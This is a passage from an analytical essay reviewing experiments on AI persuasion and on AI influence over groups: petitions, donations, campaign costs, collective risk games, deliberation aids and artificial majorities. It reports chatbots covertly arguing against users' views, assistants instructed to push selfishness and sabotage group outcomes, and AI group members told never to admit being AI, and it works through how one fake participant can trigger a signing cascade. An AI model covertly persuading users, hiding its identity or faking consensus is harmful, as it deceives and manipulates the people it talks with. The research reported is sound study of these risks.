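| Strategy in the second experiment | Rise in signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the methods | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies ranged from 16.2 to 20.6 points. They were stirring up moral emotion, getting people to imagine regretting doing nothing, giving evidence that individual actions have results, and "identity labelling", which encourages people to see themselves as people who act on their values. Evidence of results did not stand out here, although it was the only message that raised clicks in the Social Change Lab trial. Identity labelling appeals to a personal self-image. The experiment did not test appeals to social identity, such as a union organiser saying "we nurses stick together".

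If such different approaches work about equally well, much of the effect may come from what they have in common. In every version, participants spent several minutes on the petition and were urged to sign it, while the control group spent that time on the topic of sweeteners. A human making the same request might have been just as effective.

### AI against people who persuade for a living

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters, in four experiments from their other project. The first three measured opinion on British policy issues. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

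| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the first two experiments, no individual person's estimated effect was higher than AI's average.

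AI's main advantage was volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The slowed-down AI, which only tied with the coached debaters, made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for less (75%), which suggests that false claims persuaded people too.

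Facts had done little to get people to sign petitions, so in the fourth experiment the researchers told the AI to talk about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. They compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. After the chat, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p. The share of participants who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave about 13p more each.

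Being asked does not fully explain the result, because the canvassers asked too. But they were typing to strangers, without the face-to-face contact they normally rely on. The researchers also did not slow the AI down in this experiment, so it is unclear whether volume mattered for giving as it did for opinion.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Neither kind of discussion changed how much they gave, though with about 150 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the contrast with chatbots instructed to raise money fits the idea that the instruction accounts for much of their effect.

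### How long the effects last

Attitudes changed by a chatbot start to revert within weeks. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 points, but only about 5 points of that remained a month later. In other experiments, about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to the psychologist David Rand in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

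Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer, going back in September 2026 to people who had talked about policy with an AI or a human five to ten months earlier. Of these, 2,782 rated their views again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

About four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave people from the donation experiment another £1 and again asked how much they wanted to give. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. A small effect is still possible, since the AI's lead over the canvassers could have been anywhere from −2.2 to 5 points. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up.

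How much this fading matters depends on the action. A signature on a petition still counts if the signer loses interest the next day, and a party can contact its supporters on election morning, so the effect only has to last until they vote. A rent strike needs the same tenants to hold out in the third month, when the landlord is pressuring them and the effect of the conversation that persuaded them has mostly faded. Someone would have to talk to them again, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations with AI build on each other or become less effective.

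### Persuasion nobody asked for

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to persuade people without recruiting them, because its users already come back on their own. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether this could change political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

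Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

The effect may have been small because economic policy seldom came up, so people received few arguments, or because the arguments were weak when slipped into a conversation about something else. If the first explanation is right, an operator could increase the effect by steering conversations towards politics, though users would then be more likely to notice.

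A small effect on every user can also shift average opinion more than a large effect on a few. If 1% of a chatbot's users agree to an open political conversation, and it moves them by 21 points, average opinion among all users shifts by 0.21 points. Covertly arguing with every user shifts it by 1 point. Open persuasion shifts average opinion more only if about 5% or more of users take part. So the experiment is more reassuring about campaigns, which must find their own audience, than about whoever controls a chatbot that millions already use. Even then, a 1-point shift in opinion on one policy is small, and the experiment did not show that anyone would act on it.

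Outsiders can at least check whether a popular chatbot openly pushes candidates. *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes an audit in which Princeton researchers asked ChatGPT election questions through the accounts of real users in five states with close Senate races. Before the November midterms, ChatGPT said which candidate better matched the user's priorities in 2 of 576 answers. A week after the vote, when asked whom the user should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616. The audit did not measure whether the answers affected anyone's vote.

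### From one conversation to a crowd

Political campaigns have to find people who will talk to their chatbots. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. It reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, a rate of 0.9%.

Campaigns that text voters do about as well. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at a firm that sells AI texting says that 5 to 10% of people reply and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages, which works out to 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted. By July 2026, the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The firm has an interest in making its figures look good, but they agree with what the researchers found.

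Suppose, then, that a campaign contacts 100,000 sympathisers and 1% of them hold a real conversation with its AI. If the conversation raises signing by 19.7 points, as in the second petition experiment, the campaign gains

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.197 = 197 signatures.

The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of reach, using the least effective strategy in that experiment, the average and the most effective.

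| Share who hold the conversation | 16.2 pp | 19.7 pp | 23.7 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 162 | 197 | 237 |
| 2% | 324 | 394 | 474 |
| 10% | 1,620 | 1,970 | 2,370 |
| Everyone | 16,200 | 19,700 | 23,700 |

If 1% of sympathisers talk to the AI, switching from the worst strategy to the best gains 75 signatures, while raising that share to 2% gains about 200. This is consistent with the view that reach is the main limit, and Hackenburg and colleagues say much the same about their own results.

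The figure of 197 could be too low or too high. The 19.7 points are an average that includes people who did not support the petition, and sympathisers might respond more strongly. But the few people who answer a campaign's text are probably its keenest supporters, and many of them would have signed if the campaign had sent only a link. Participants in the experiments also spent several minutes with the AI because they were paid to, whereas an unpaid voter may stop after two messages.

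Small groups differ because they may already have their members' attention. If half of the 500 tenants on the estate talked with an assistant set up by their association, the same effect would add about 49 signatures, or a tenth of all the tenants. But a neighbour who can get 250 tenants to use the assistant could perhaps get them to sign without it.

### What a persuaded person costs

Chen and colleagues also compared the cost of persuading voters by different methods. Their Meta advertisement that offered participants no payment cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. Offering $1 to take part reduced this to $2.64, and recruiting through a survey website reduced it to $2.39. They assumed that each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, or one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations. On that assumption,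 each persuaded voter costs between $48 and $74, compared with their estimate of $100 for video advertisements on YouTube.

That comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect is assumed to survive outside a survey. People in a survey have to watch the advertisement, while viewers at home look away, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate how much of the effect would remain in real life. The estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest estimate for advertisements and did not discount the chatbot's effect. With the median estimate, an advertisement would change the minds of 0.7% of viewers, and persuading one voter would cost about $7, roughly a seventh to a tenth of the cost with the chatbot. They acknowledge that the chatbot's effect might also be smaller in real life.

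Better models narrow the price gap but do not close it. The 2025 experiments used versions of Anthropic's Claude that were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested later models from four companies and found them clearly more persuasive. On immigration, the models in their first experiment raised support by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by nearly 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for an advertisement. At best, this would cut the chatbot's price by a little more than half, leaving it still well above $7.

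Mobilisation looks more cost-effective because the immediate effect is what matters. At $2.64 to $3.68 per conversation and 19.7 extra signatures per hundred conversations, each extra signature would cost about $13 to $19. This estimate is rough because it combines American prices with a British effect, and it holds only as long as people keep answering the advertisements. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their paid advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 57,000 votes, or less than one for every 2,000 people who saw it.

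### How people judge an approach by AI

A campaign that contacts 100,000 people and talks with 1,000 of them also leaves an impression on the other 99,000. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied that impression with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person named a political issue they cared about and then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them. The study randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or a chatbot and whether it aimed to inform people or persuade them.

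In both countries, people judged the chatbot more harshly on five of six measures. On seven-point scales, they rated it nearly 0.6 points less acceptable and the organisation behind it about half a point worse. They were also more inclined to avoid future campaigns, felt a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, and expected less good to come of the conversation. People also disliked outreach that aimed to persuade, whoever carried it out. The objections to chatbots and to persuasion did not reinforce each other, although the researchers had expected a persuasive chatbot to provoke an especially strong reaction. In Britain, the two objections partly overlapped.

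The exception was willingness to take part, which was the same for a chatbot as for a human. Dislike of AI is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so few people answer campaign bots. Most people may not want to discuss politics with a campaign, especially one they disagree with. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, so it might reach a few people canvassers can't. The American data did not clearly show the same pattern.

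These half-points could matter more than they seem to. In the example with 197 extra signatures, the gain would disappear if the approach put off one in 500 of the people who did not reply, assuming those put off would otherwise have signed. It is uncertain whether it would, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people to imagine hearing from opponents, and sympathisers may forgive their own side for using AI. Hiding the use of AI would avoid the penalty only until someone found out, and it may not make the messages more persuasive. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot presented as human was no more persuasive than one identified as an AI.

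### What a field experiment would have to show

In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns had a chance to test whether AI gets people to act. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns using AI to text voters, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who is "personally pretty against AI". But no campaign or research group appears to have published a randomised trial of AI outreach from those elections so far, and without one it is very hard to tell what effect the texts had.

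It is hard to tell from election results whether AI-generated advertisements changed how people voted. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on these advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, and that two Democrats attacked in them, Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico, still won. Without the advertisements, they might have won by more, or by less if the advertisements backfired. The advertisements were also videos, which can't answer a voter's questions.

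*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as powerful outside experiments as inside them, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This is a fair argument against very large effects, but a much weaker one against effects of the size calculated above. If AI conversations raised turnout by 19.7 points among 1% of voters, overall turnout would rise by 0.2 points, which nobody would notice in an election result.

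A useful trial would randomly divide known supporters into four groups that receive either no message, an ordinary text with a link, messages from a human volunteer, or messages from an AI. The researchers would compare everyone in each group, including those who never replied, because people who reply differ from people who don't. They would use records, such as the public files that show which Americans voted, to measure who acted, and check months later whether the same people were still active.

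If about half of the people on the list normally vote, such a trial would need about a million people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. A smaller trial could wait until someone replies and only then randomly assign the AI to urge them to vote or to talk about something neutral. If the conversation raised turnout by 2 points, about 10,000 people in each group would be enough, and the texting firm in the KERA News story had already held that many conversations by July. This design would miss any annoyance among people who ignored the text, but it would show whether AI can get people to act when they aren't paid to listen.

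Neither version would show whether the people who acted led others to act too. To find that out, researchers would have to randomise whole workplaces, housing estates or towns, offer the AI to some members of each, and count how many of the other members acted.

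## What a group achieves when AI advises its members

Researchers have already run small versions of such a trial, in which strangers play for money in groups that win or lose together. Private advice to each member changed what the groups achieved. The biggest change was harmful and came from AI assistants that the researchers had told to encourage selfishness. Assistants that encouraged cooperation helped only briefly, and some other AI advisers don't seem to have helped at all.

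### The collective risk game

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, had 1,283 people play a collective risk game, in which a group has to pay enough into a shared pot to prevent a disaster, in this case a fictional flood. People played in groups of five and could not talk to one another. In each of five rounds, every player received ten tokens, worth 5 cents each, and chose how many to pay in. If the group paid in at least 30 tokens, the players kept whatever they had left. If it paid in less, there was an 80% chance that the flood would come and they would all lose what they had kept that round. Players saw the group's total but not what anyone else had given.

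The free-rider problem is milder here than for the tenants. Suppose the other four players give 24 tokens. A player who adds the missing 6 keeps 4 for certain, while a player who adds nothing has a 20% chance of keeping 10, which is worth 2 on average. A player therefore does better on average by contributing when their own tokens decide the result, but not when the others have already given 30 or have given so little that one person can't make up the difference. Players have to guess which situation they are in, and an adviser can influence the guess.

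The researchers randomly assigned whole groups to six conditions. Control players made one choice per round. The other players made a first choice, received a message or chatted with an AI assistant, and then confirmed or changed their choice. One set of groups received a fixed message recommending generous contributions. In the remaining groups, each player chatted privately for at least 30 seconds with an assistant that encouraged them to give either more or less. Some assistants tailored their arguments to the player's answers in a test of how they like to divide money between themselves and others. For example, a personalised cooperative assistant would talk about duty to someone who liked to share, and about protecting their own earnings to someone who didn't.

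| Condition | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds won out of five | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

Players with the personalised selfish assistant gave 14% less than control players, but their groups won 46% fewer rounds because each group of five had to reach a target of 30 tokens, an average of 6 per player. Control players gave an average of 6.30 tokens, or 31.5 per group, only 1.5 more than needed. Players with the selfish assistant gave 5.41 on average, which leaves a group about 3 tokens short. A group that narrowly misses the target gets nothing for its contributions unless it is lucky. The target also magnified the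 effect of the cooperative assistant, whose players gave 5% more than control players and won 14% more rounds.

The selfish advice also reduced the earnings of the people who followed it. With the personalised version, they earned an average of 49 cents, when they could have expected 50 cents if they had all given nothing in every round and relied on luck. The most a group could reliably earn was $1.00 per player, by paying in exactly 30 tokens each time. Control players earned 68 cents, and the better of the two cooperative assistants raised that by only 4 cents.

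The advice might have worked if only one member of each group had received it. A typical control group gives 31.5 tokens, so it still wins with 30.5 if one player gives a token less than usual, but loses with 26.5 if all five do. One participant told the assistant that the group had reached 31 when they gave 8, so it might still reach 30 if they gave 7. That is correct as long as the other four players give as much as before.

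### Why the selfish advice lasted longer

The cooperative assistants clearly raised contributions in the first round, but the effect faded even though players kept talking to them. The selfish assistants' effect remained significant throughout the game. Møller and colleagues worry that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation, which would help anyone trying to sabotage a group.

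But the selfish assistants recommended larger changes, typically giving 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative ones suggested giving about 1 more. Groups also had more room to get worse than to improve, because control groups already won three-quarters of their rounds. And tokens above the target are wasted, so a group that wins with 33 has a good reason to give less next time. A group that fails with 27 may recover, or its members may conclude that the others can't be relied on and give even less. To test whether selfishness is more durable, researchers would need assistants that recommend changes of the same size, in groups that start by winning about half of their rounds.

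Players also responded differently depending on their outlook. Among those who liked to share, only the selfish assistants had an effect over the whole game. Among the more individualistic players, the personalised cooperative assistant raised contributions. In the petition experiments, by contrast, AI mostly got existing supporters to act. This may be because a supporter who hasn't signed can still do so, while a generous player already giving 7 tokens has little reason to give more.

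The experiment covered one kind of game, played by strangers for small sums. Each condition had only about 50 groups. Many groups lost players, so the researchers lowered the target to match the number still playing. The analysis included an average of 4.2 people per game. Control players also had no chance to reconsider their choice, but this probably matters little, since players who saw the fixed message did and won almost exactly as often as control players. A bigger difference from ordinary life is that members of real groups can usually talk to one another and see who isn't contributing.

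### Advice that did not improve coordination

Qiao, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas were more negative about helpful advice in *Norms in Conflict* (2026), a working paper on why AI advisers fail to improve coordination between people. Møller and colleagues list it among several studies in which AI had little or no effect on cooperation. They suggest that the advisers in such studies mostly filled gaps in people's knowledge or helped them reason strategically, whereas the assistants in Møller and colleagues' own study tried to persuade. This would fit the petition experiments, where facts changed attitudes but produced no more signatures than other approaches did. The two results differ less than this suggests, because the persuasive assistants' benefit had mostly disappeared by the second round.

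Even correct advice can fail if it seems unfair. Suppose a group is falling short of its target because two members give almost nothing. An assistant might rightly tell a third member that giving 8 tokens would let the group reach it, but that person may refuse to pay for the other two. Møller and colleagues found that players resisted suggestions to raise their contributions more than suggestions to lower them. One wrote, "I'll stick with 5 and hope the others do what they should".

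In *Chatbot or Humanaut* (2024), people playing games cooperated more after advice from a human than after advice from AI. One game was a stag hunt, in which both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. The paper suggests that AI may lack empathy, or that people find it easier to excuse their own selfishness when the advice comes from a machine. Models in 2024 were much less persuasive than current ones, so this gap may have narrowed.

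In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) warned that machine help could also unintentionally suppress useful social norms. Drivers on a narrow road, for instance, may take turns giving way because each expects the other to return the favour. If a machine handles the encounter, they have less chance to build that expectation.

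In principle, a shared adviser could solve the collective risk game. It would tell all five players to give 6 tokens and tell each that the others had received the same advice. If they believed this, nobody could gain by giving less, and everyone would earn the full dollar. This would create common knowledge, as reading out the employees' views at a staff meeting would. But the assistants in Møller and colleagues' study talked to players separately and urged each one to give more, so players had to guess what the others would do.

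### Helping groups to agree

Other researchers use AI to help groups discuss a question or find common ground. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts statements that might express views they share, and another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system picks the drafts likely to win the broadest support. The members then rank and criticise these, and the AI writes a revised version. In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

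That is a modest preference, and the members exchanged views only through the machine. A statement that everyone can accept may also leave out the point they need to decide. For example, tenants might all endorse "repairs should be prompt and rents fair" and still disagree about whether to withhold the rent.

In more recent work, AI has prepared people for a discussion without taking part in it. For *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, which asked what they believed, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a control group watched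 an unrelated video.

Groups that had talked with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups on an index of discussion quality, which includes how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. This means a typical chatbot group would score higher than about 62% of control groups. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed.

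The scores came from the same AI model that had guided the reflection. Li and colleagues checked them against another model and had people check 108 messages, and the agreement was good. Still, people who spend seven minutes with a model might learn to write in a way that it rates highly. The index also can't show whether people reached a better decision, because it measures how they argue.

Junior members may also be afraid to disagree, which hinders good discussion. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies with 96 people in 24 groups. Three members of each group played senior colleagues who agreed with one another, and the fourth played a junior colleague in the minority. Each group discussed decisions such as whom to promote to team leader. In one version, an AI system joined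 in after every eight messages to question the majority's view. In the other, the junior member could also send the AI system private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

When the AI made its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and participants were more satisfied. When it passed on dissent that junior members sent it privately, they contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied, although the researchers had designed the private channel to protect them. Lee and colleagues warn that passing on dissent in this way can hide the fact that a person holds the view, or lead the group to discount it. The experiment had only 24 junior members, so both results need repeating, but they suggest that an organisation could not judge such a tool by counting how often people speak up.

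AI might also bring people's opinions closer together before they meet. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested this in two trials in the United States. In the first, 811 people rated their support for aid to Ukraine on a seven-point scale, whose midpoint meant keeping aid at its current level. They could then talk for six minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued for the midpoint, or with one that tried to leave their opinions unchanged. The first version reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with the second, and part of the effect was still detectable a month later. The comparison may overstate the effect, because the second version was instructed to make people more confident in the view they already held.

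The second trial, with 838 people, was about immigration. It compared talking with an AI to talking with a human who held an opposing view and could earn $1 by changing the participant's mind, and to reading a page that listed the same arguments. All three reduced polarisation by roughly 10 points, with no significant difference between them, though people enjoyed talking with the AI more. None of the three significantly changed how much money participants gave to someone who disagreed with them, so it is doubtful that people who disagreed would have worked together any better.

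Nobody in these trials took part in a group discussion. Moving people towards the middle can also change what a group decides. Suppose five members of a committee are at 6 on the scale and one is at 2, for an average of 5.3. If a chatbot moves each of them halfway to the midpoint of 4, the average falls to 4.7. The members are closer together but support the policy less on average, and whoever chose the midpoint has influenced the result.

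### When every member consults the same model

Li and colleagues also found that people who had reflected with the chatbot changed their minds before the discussion, while the others changed theirs during it. The earlier change may do no harm if the chatbot is neutral. But if all the members settle their views with the same model before they meet, they can share its mistakes, as in the earlier example of 100 people estimating the cost of a bridge.

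Suppose a committee of five answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If each member is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the committee will be right about 84% of the time, because at least three members have to be wrong for it to fail. If all five instead follow a model that is right 80% of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but the committee's accuracy falls to 80% because they are all wrong on the same questions.

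In practice, people usually combine advice with their own judgement. Suppose the members of a group are estimating a cost. On their own, each is typically wrong by σ, and their errors are unrelated. They all ask a model that is typically wrong by τ and gives everyone the same answer. If each member gives the model's answer a weight of w and their own estimate a weight of 1 − w, the typical error of the average of n people is

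√[(1 − w)²σ² / n + w²τ²].

A larger group reduces the error that comes from people's own mistakes, but not the error that comes from the model. The table shows what happens if people are typically wrong by 10, the model is wrong by 5, and everyone settles halfway between their own answer and the model's.

| People in the group | Typical error without AI | Typical error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
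| 5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

A committee of five should therefore use the model, but a group of a hundred would do better without it, even though it makes each member much more accurate. The break-even group size is (σ²/τ²) × (2 − w)/w, which is 12 in this example and would be 300 if the model were typically wrong by only 1. Shared advice should therefore help larger groups as models improve. Real people read the same newspapers and make some of the same mistakes even without AI, so the averages in the middle column are too optimistic and the true break-even size is probably higher.

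The same arithmetic applies to actions. If five players in the collective risk game each independently give 1 token more or less than usual, the group's total typically changes by about 2.2 tokens. If the same advice moves them all in the same direction, the total changes by 5 tokens, and the control groups had only 1.5 tokens to spare.

Evidence is mixed on how well people combine AI's judgement with their own. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described giving radiologists the assessments of an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists moved towards its view but on average became no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain. If all the radiologists in a hospital used that system, they would tend to make their extra mistakes on the same scans, so a colleague's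 second opinion would catch fewer of them.

Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that a slightly weaker AI can improve a team's performance more than the most accurate one if the weaker AI has learned from information that the human does not have.

The same AI model can give different answers to the same question. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) quotes a paper by Serafin Grundl in which AI systems and human economists did the same tasks estimating cause and effect. Repeated runs of the same model produced quite different estimates, though the humans' estimates included more extreme ones. In *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), simulated investors based on language models held differing beliefs about when to withdraw their money from a fund. Investors based on a simpler learning method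 coordinated better, but they withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile.

Variation between answers helps only if the answers are wrong in different directions. If a model's estimates of a bridge's cost range from £60 million to £80 million and the bridge will cost £100 million, a committee that relies on them will set aside too little, however many times it consults the model. To measure how much independence a group loses, researchers have to compare its members' answers with the truth as well as with one another.

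### How to compare groups with and without AI

The existing experiments don't show whether AI advice helps or harms groups on balance. Most measure how people talk, how they feel or what they believe, rather than what the group achieves. As an exception, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared how well teams assessed whether social science research was reproducible. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. Møller and colleagues also measured a joint result, but their AI assistants had instructions to push people in one direction. Most people who ask a chatbot whether to join a strike or what a bridge will cost use one that has no instructions to make them selfish or generous.

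A better experiment would use ordinary assistants without hidden instructions and randomly assign groups to have no AI, one shared model, or a different model for each member. It should include a task with a known answer, where independent judgement is valuable, and a threshold game, where members need to coordinate. If groups with different models did better on the first task than groups with a shared one, even though their members were equally accurate as individuals, then the shared model would be making members' judgements less independent. Groups with a shared model might do better on the threshold game, because sharing a model makes it easier for members to predict one another.

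Researchers should also vary how many members have an assistant, since advice that benefits one person can be ruinous when five people follow it, and they should vary what the assistant does. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for this. Its 243 participants bargained in groups of three, and each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each: an adviser, a coach, or a delegate that acts for the user.

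These experiments would have to be large. Suppose good advice raises the share of rounds that groups win from 75% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a single round, researchers would need about 1,100 groups in each condition, more than 20 times as many as Møller and colleagues had. Having each group play several rounds would reduce the number of groups needed, but not in proportion, because a group that fails in one round is more likely to fail in the next.

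## Whether artificial majorities change what a group thinks

The assistants in those experiments advised people privately. An AI system can also join a group's conversation and pass for one of its members, or for several. When those several agree with one another, they form an artificial majority, and their view looks like the group's opinion. Recent experiments suggest that people rarely recognise AI members and often shift their opinions towards theirs. Outside the laboratory, though, nobody seems to have shown that an artificial majority changed what a real community thinks, and most of the operations caught so far drew little response.

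### One fake participant

Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign an open letter online. They have the same thresholds as Granovetter's stalled crowd: 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99. Only the person with a threshold of 0 signs.

Now someone adds one fake name, and everybody believes it belongs to a colleague. The two people at 2 see two names and sign. The letter then has four names, three of them real, which is enough for the people at 3 and 4. Their signatures bring in the people at 5 and 6, and so on until all 100 employees have signed.

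The fake name is needed only at the start. Once both people at 2 have signed, each can see two real names besides their own, and the person at 3 can see three. If the fake name were removed then, everyone would still end up signing. Exposing the trick later would undo the result only if people were angry enough to withdraw their signatures.

The general rule changes only slightly. If f is the number of fake participants divided by the number of real people, then

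r(t + 1) = F[r(t) + f].

An operator can make a crowd more likely to grow without knowing anyone's threshold. In Granovetter's city, about half of the random crowds of 100 stopped at one participant or none. Adding one fake participant whom everyone believes is real lowers that share to about 23%, and adding two lowers it to about 10%.

The example assumes that everyone can see who has signed, that each person's threshold is known and fixed, and that nobody suspects a fake. Real groups are less predictable, since people see only some of what others do, give more weight to what friends do, and sometimes join early.

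Suspicion makes the biggest difference. Suppose the employees count each name as half a person, because any of them might be fake. Three fake names would then bring in only three more people before the letter stalled again. Suspicion would also hold back a genuine letter. In Granovetter's other crowd, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on, the person with a threshold of 1 would count the first signature as half a supporter and wait. This may be why Schroeder and colleagues think some operators would welcome being exposed, since people who have learned about fake supporters may also start to doubt real ones.

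### Whether people notice

If people could usually tell which members of a group were AI, they could ignore those and trust the rest. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell, with 786 participants in 471 groups of three. Some groups had one or two AI members, and the researchers did not tell participants that AI might be present. Each group chatted by text for ten minutes about a survival exercise, a moral dilemma or a film plot. Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they weren't sure.

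They identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but they also said this of 27.6% of the humans. Both figures matter, because someone who called everybody AI would catch every AI member without being able to tell them apart from people. Researchers combine the two in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means guessing. Someone who caught 84% of the AI members and wrongly accused 16% of the humans would score about 2. The participants scored 0.117, which is not significantly different from 0. If half of all teammates were AI, an unbiased judge with that score would be right about 52% of the time.

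The conversations contained clues to which member was the AI, since software could identify it in about 95% of the groups with two humans and one AI. People tended to look for the wrong clues. They suspected teammates who replied quickly, although the AI members tended to take longer across all the groups. They also took a conversational style as a sign of a human, although the AI members were more conversational than the humans.

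People might be better at spotting the AI members if they were warned, or after months in the same forum. The researchers had also told the AI members to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being AI. But an operator would give the same instructions, and ten minutes is longer than most people spend on a stranger's comments.

Mistaking real supporters for fake ones matters as much as failing to spot the fakes. People who discount the accounts they suspect will discount real supporters almost as often as fake ones, much as the employees did when they counted every name as half a person.

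### Whether agreement among AI agents changes minds

Even if AI agents go undetected, they may not influence anyone. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 127 people in the UK and the US chatted with three AI agents at once. Participants discussed a factual claim and a question of values for four rounds each. Before and after each round, they rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100.

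Some participants had all three agents disagree with them throughout. Others had one agent disagree and two take their side. In a third version, the two supportive agents changed sides, one in the third round and the other in the fourth.

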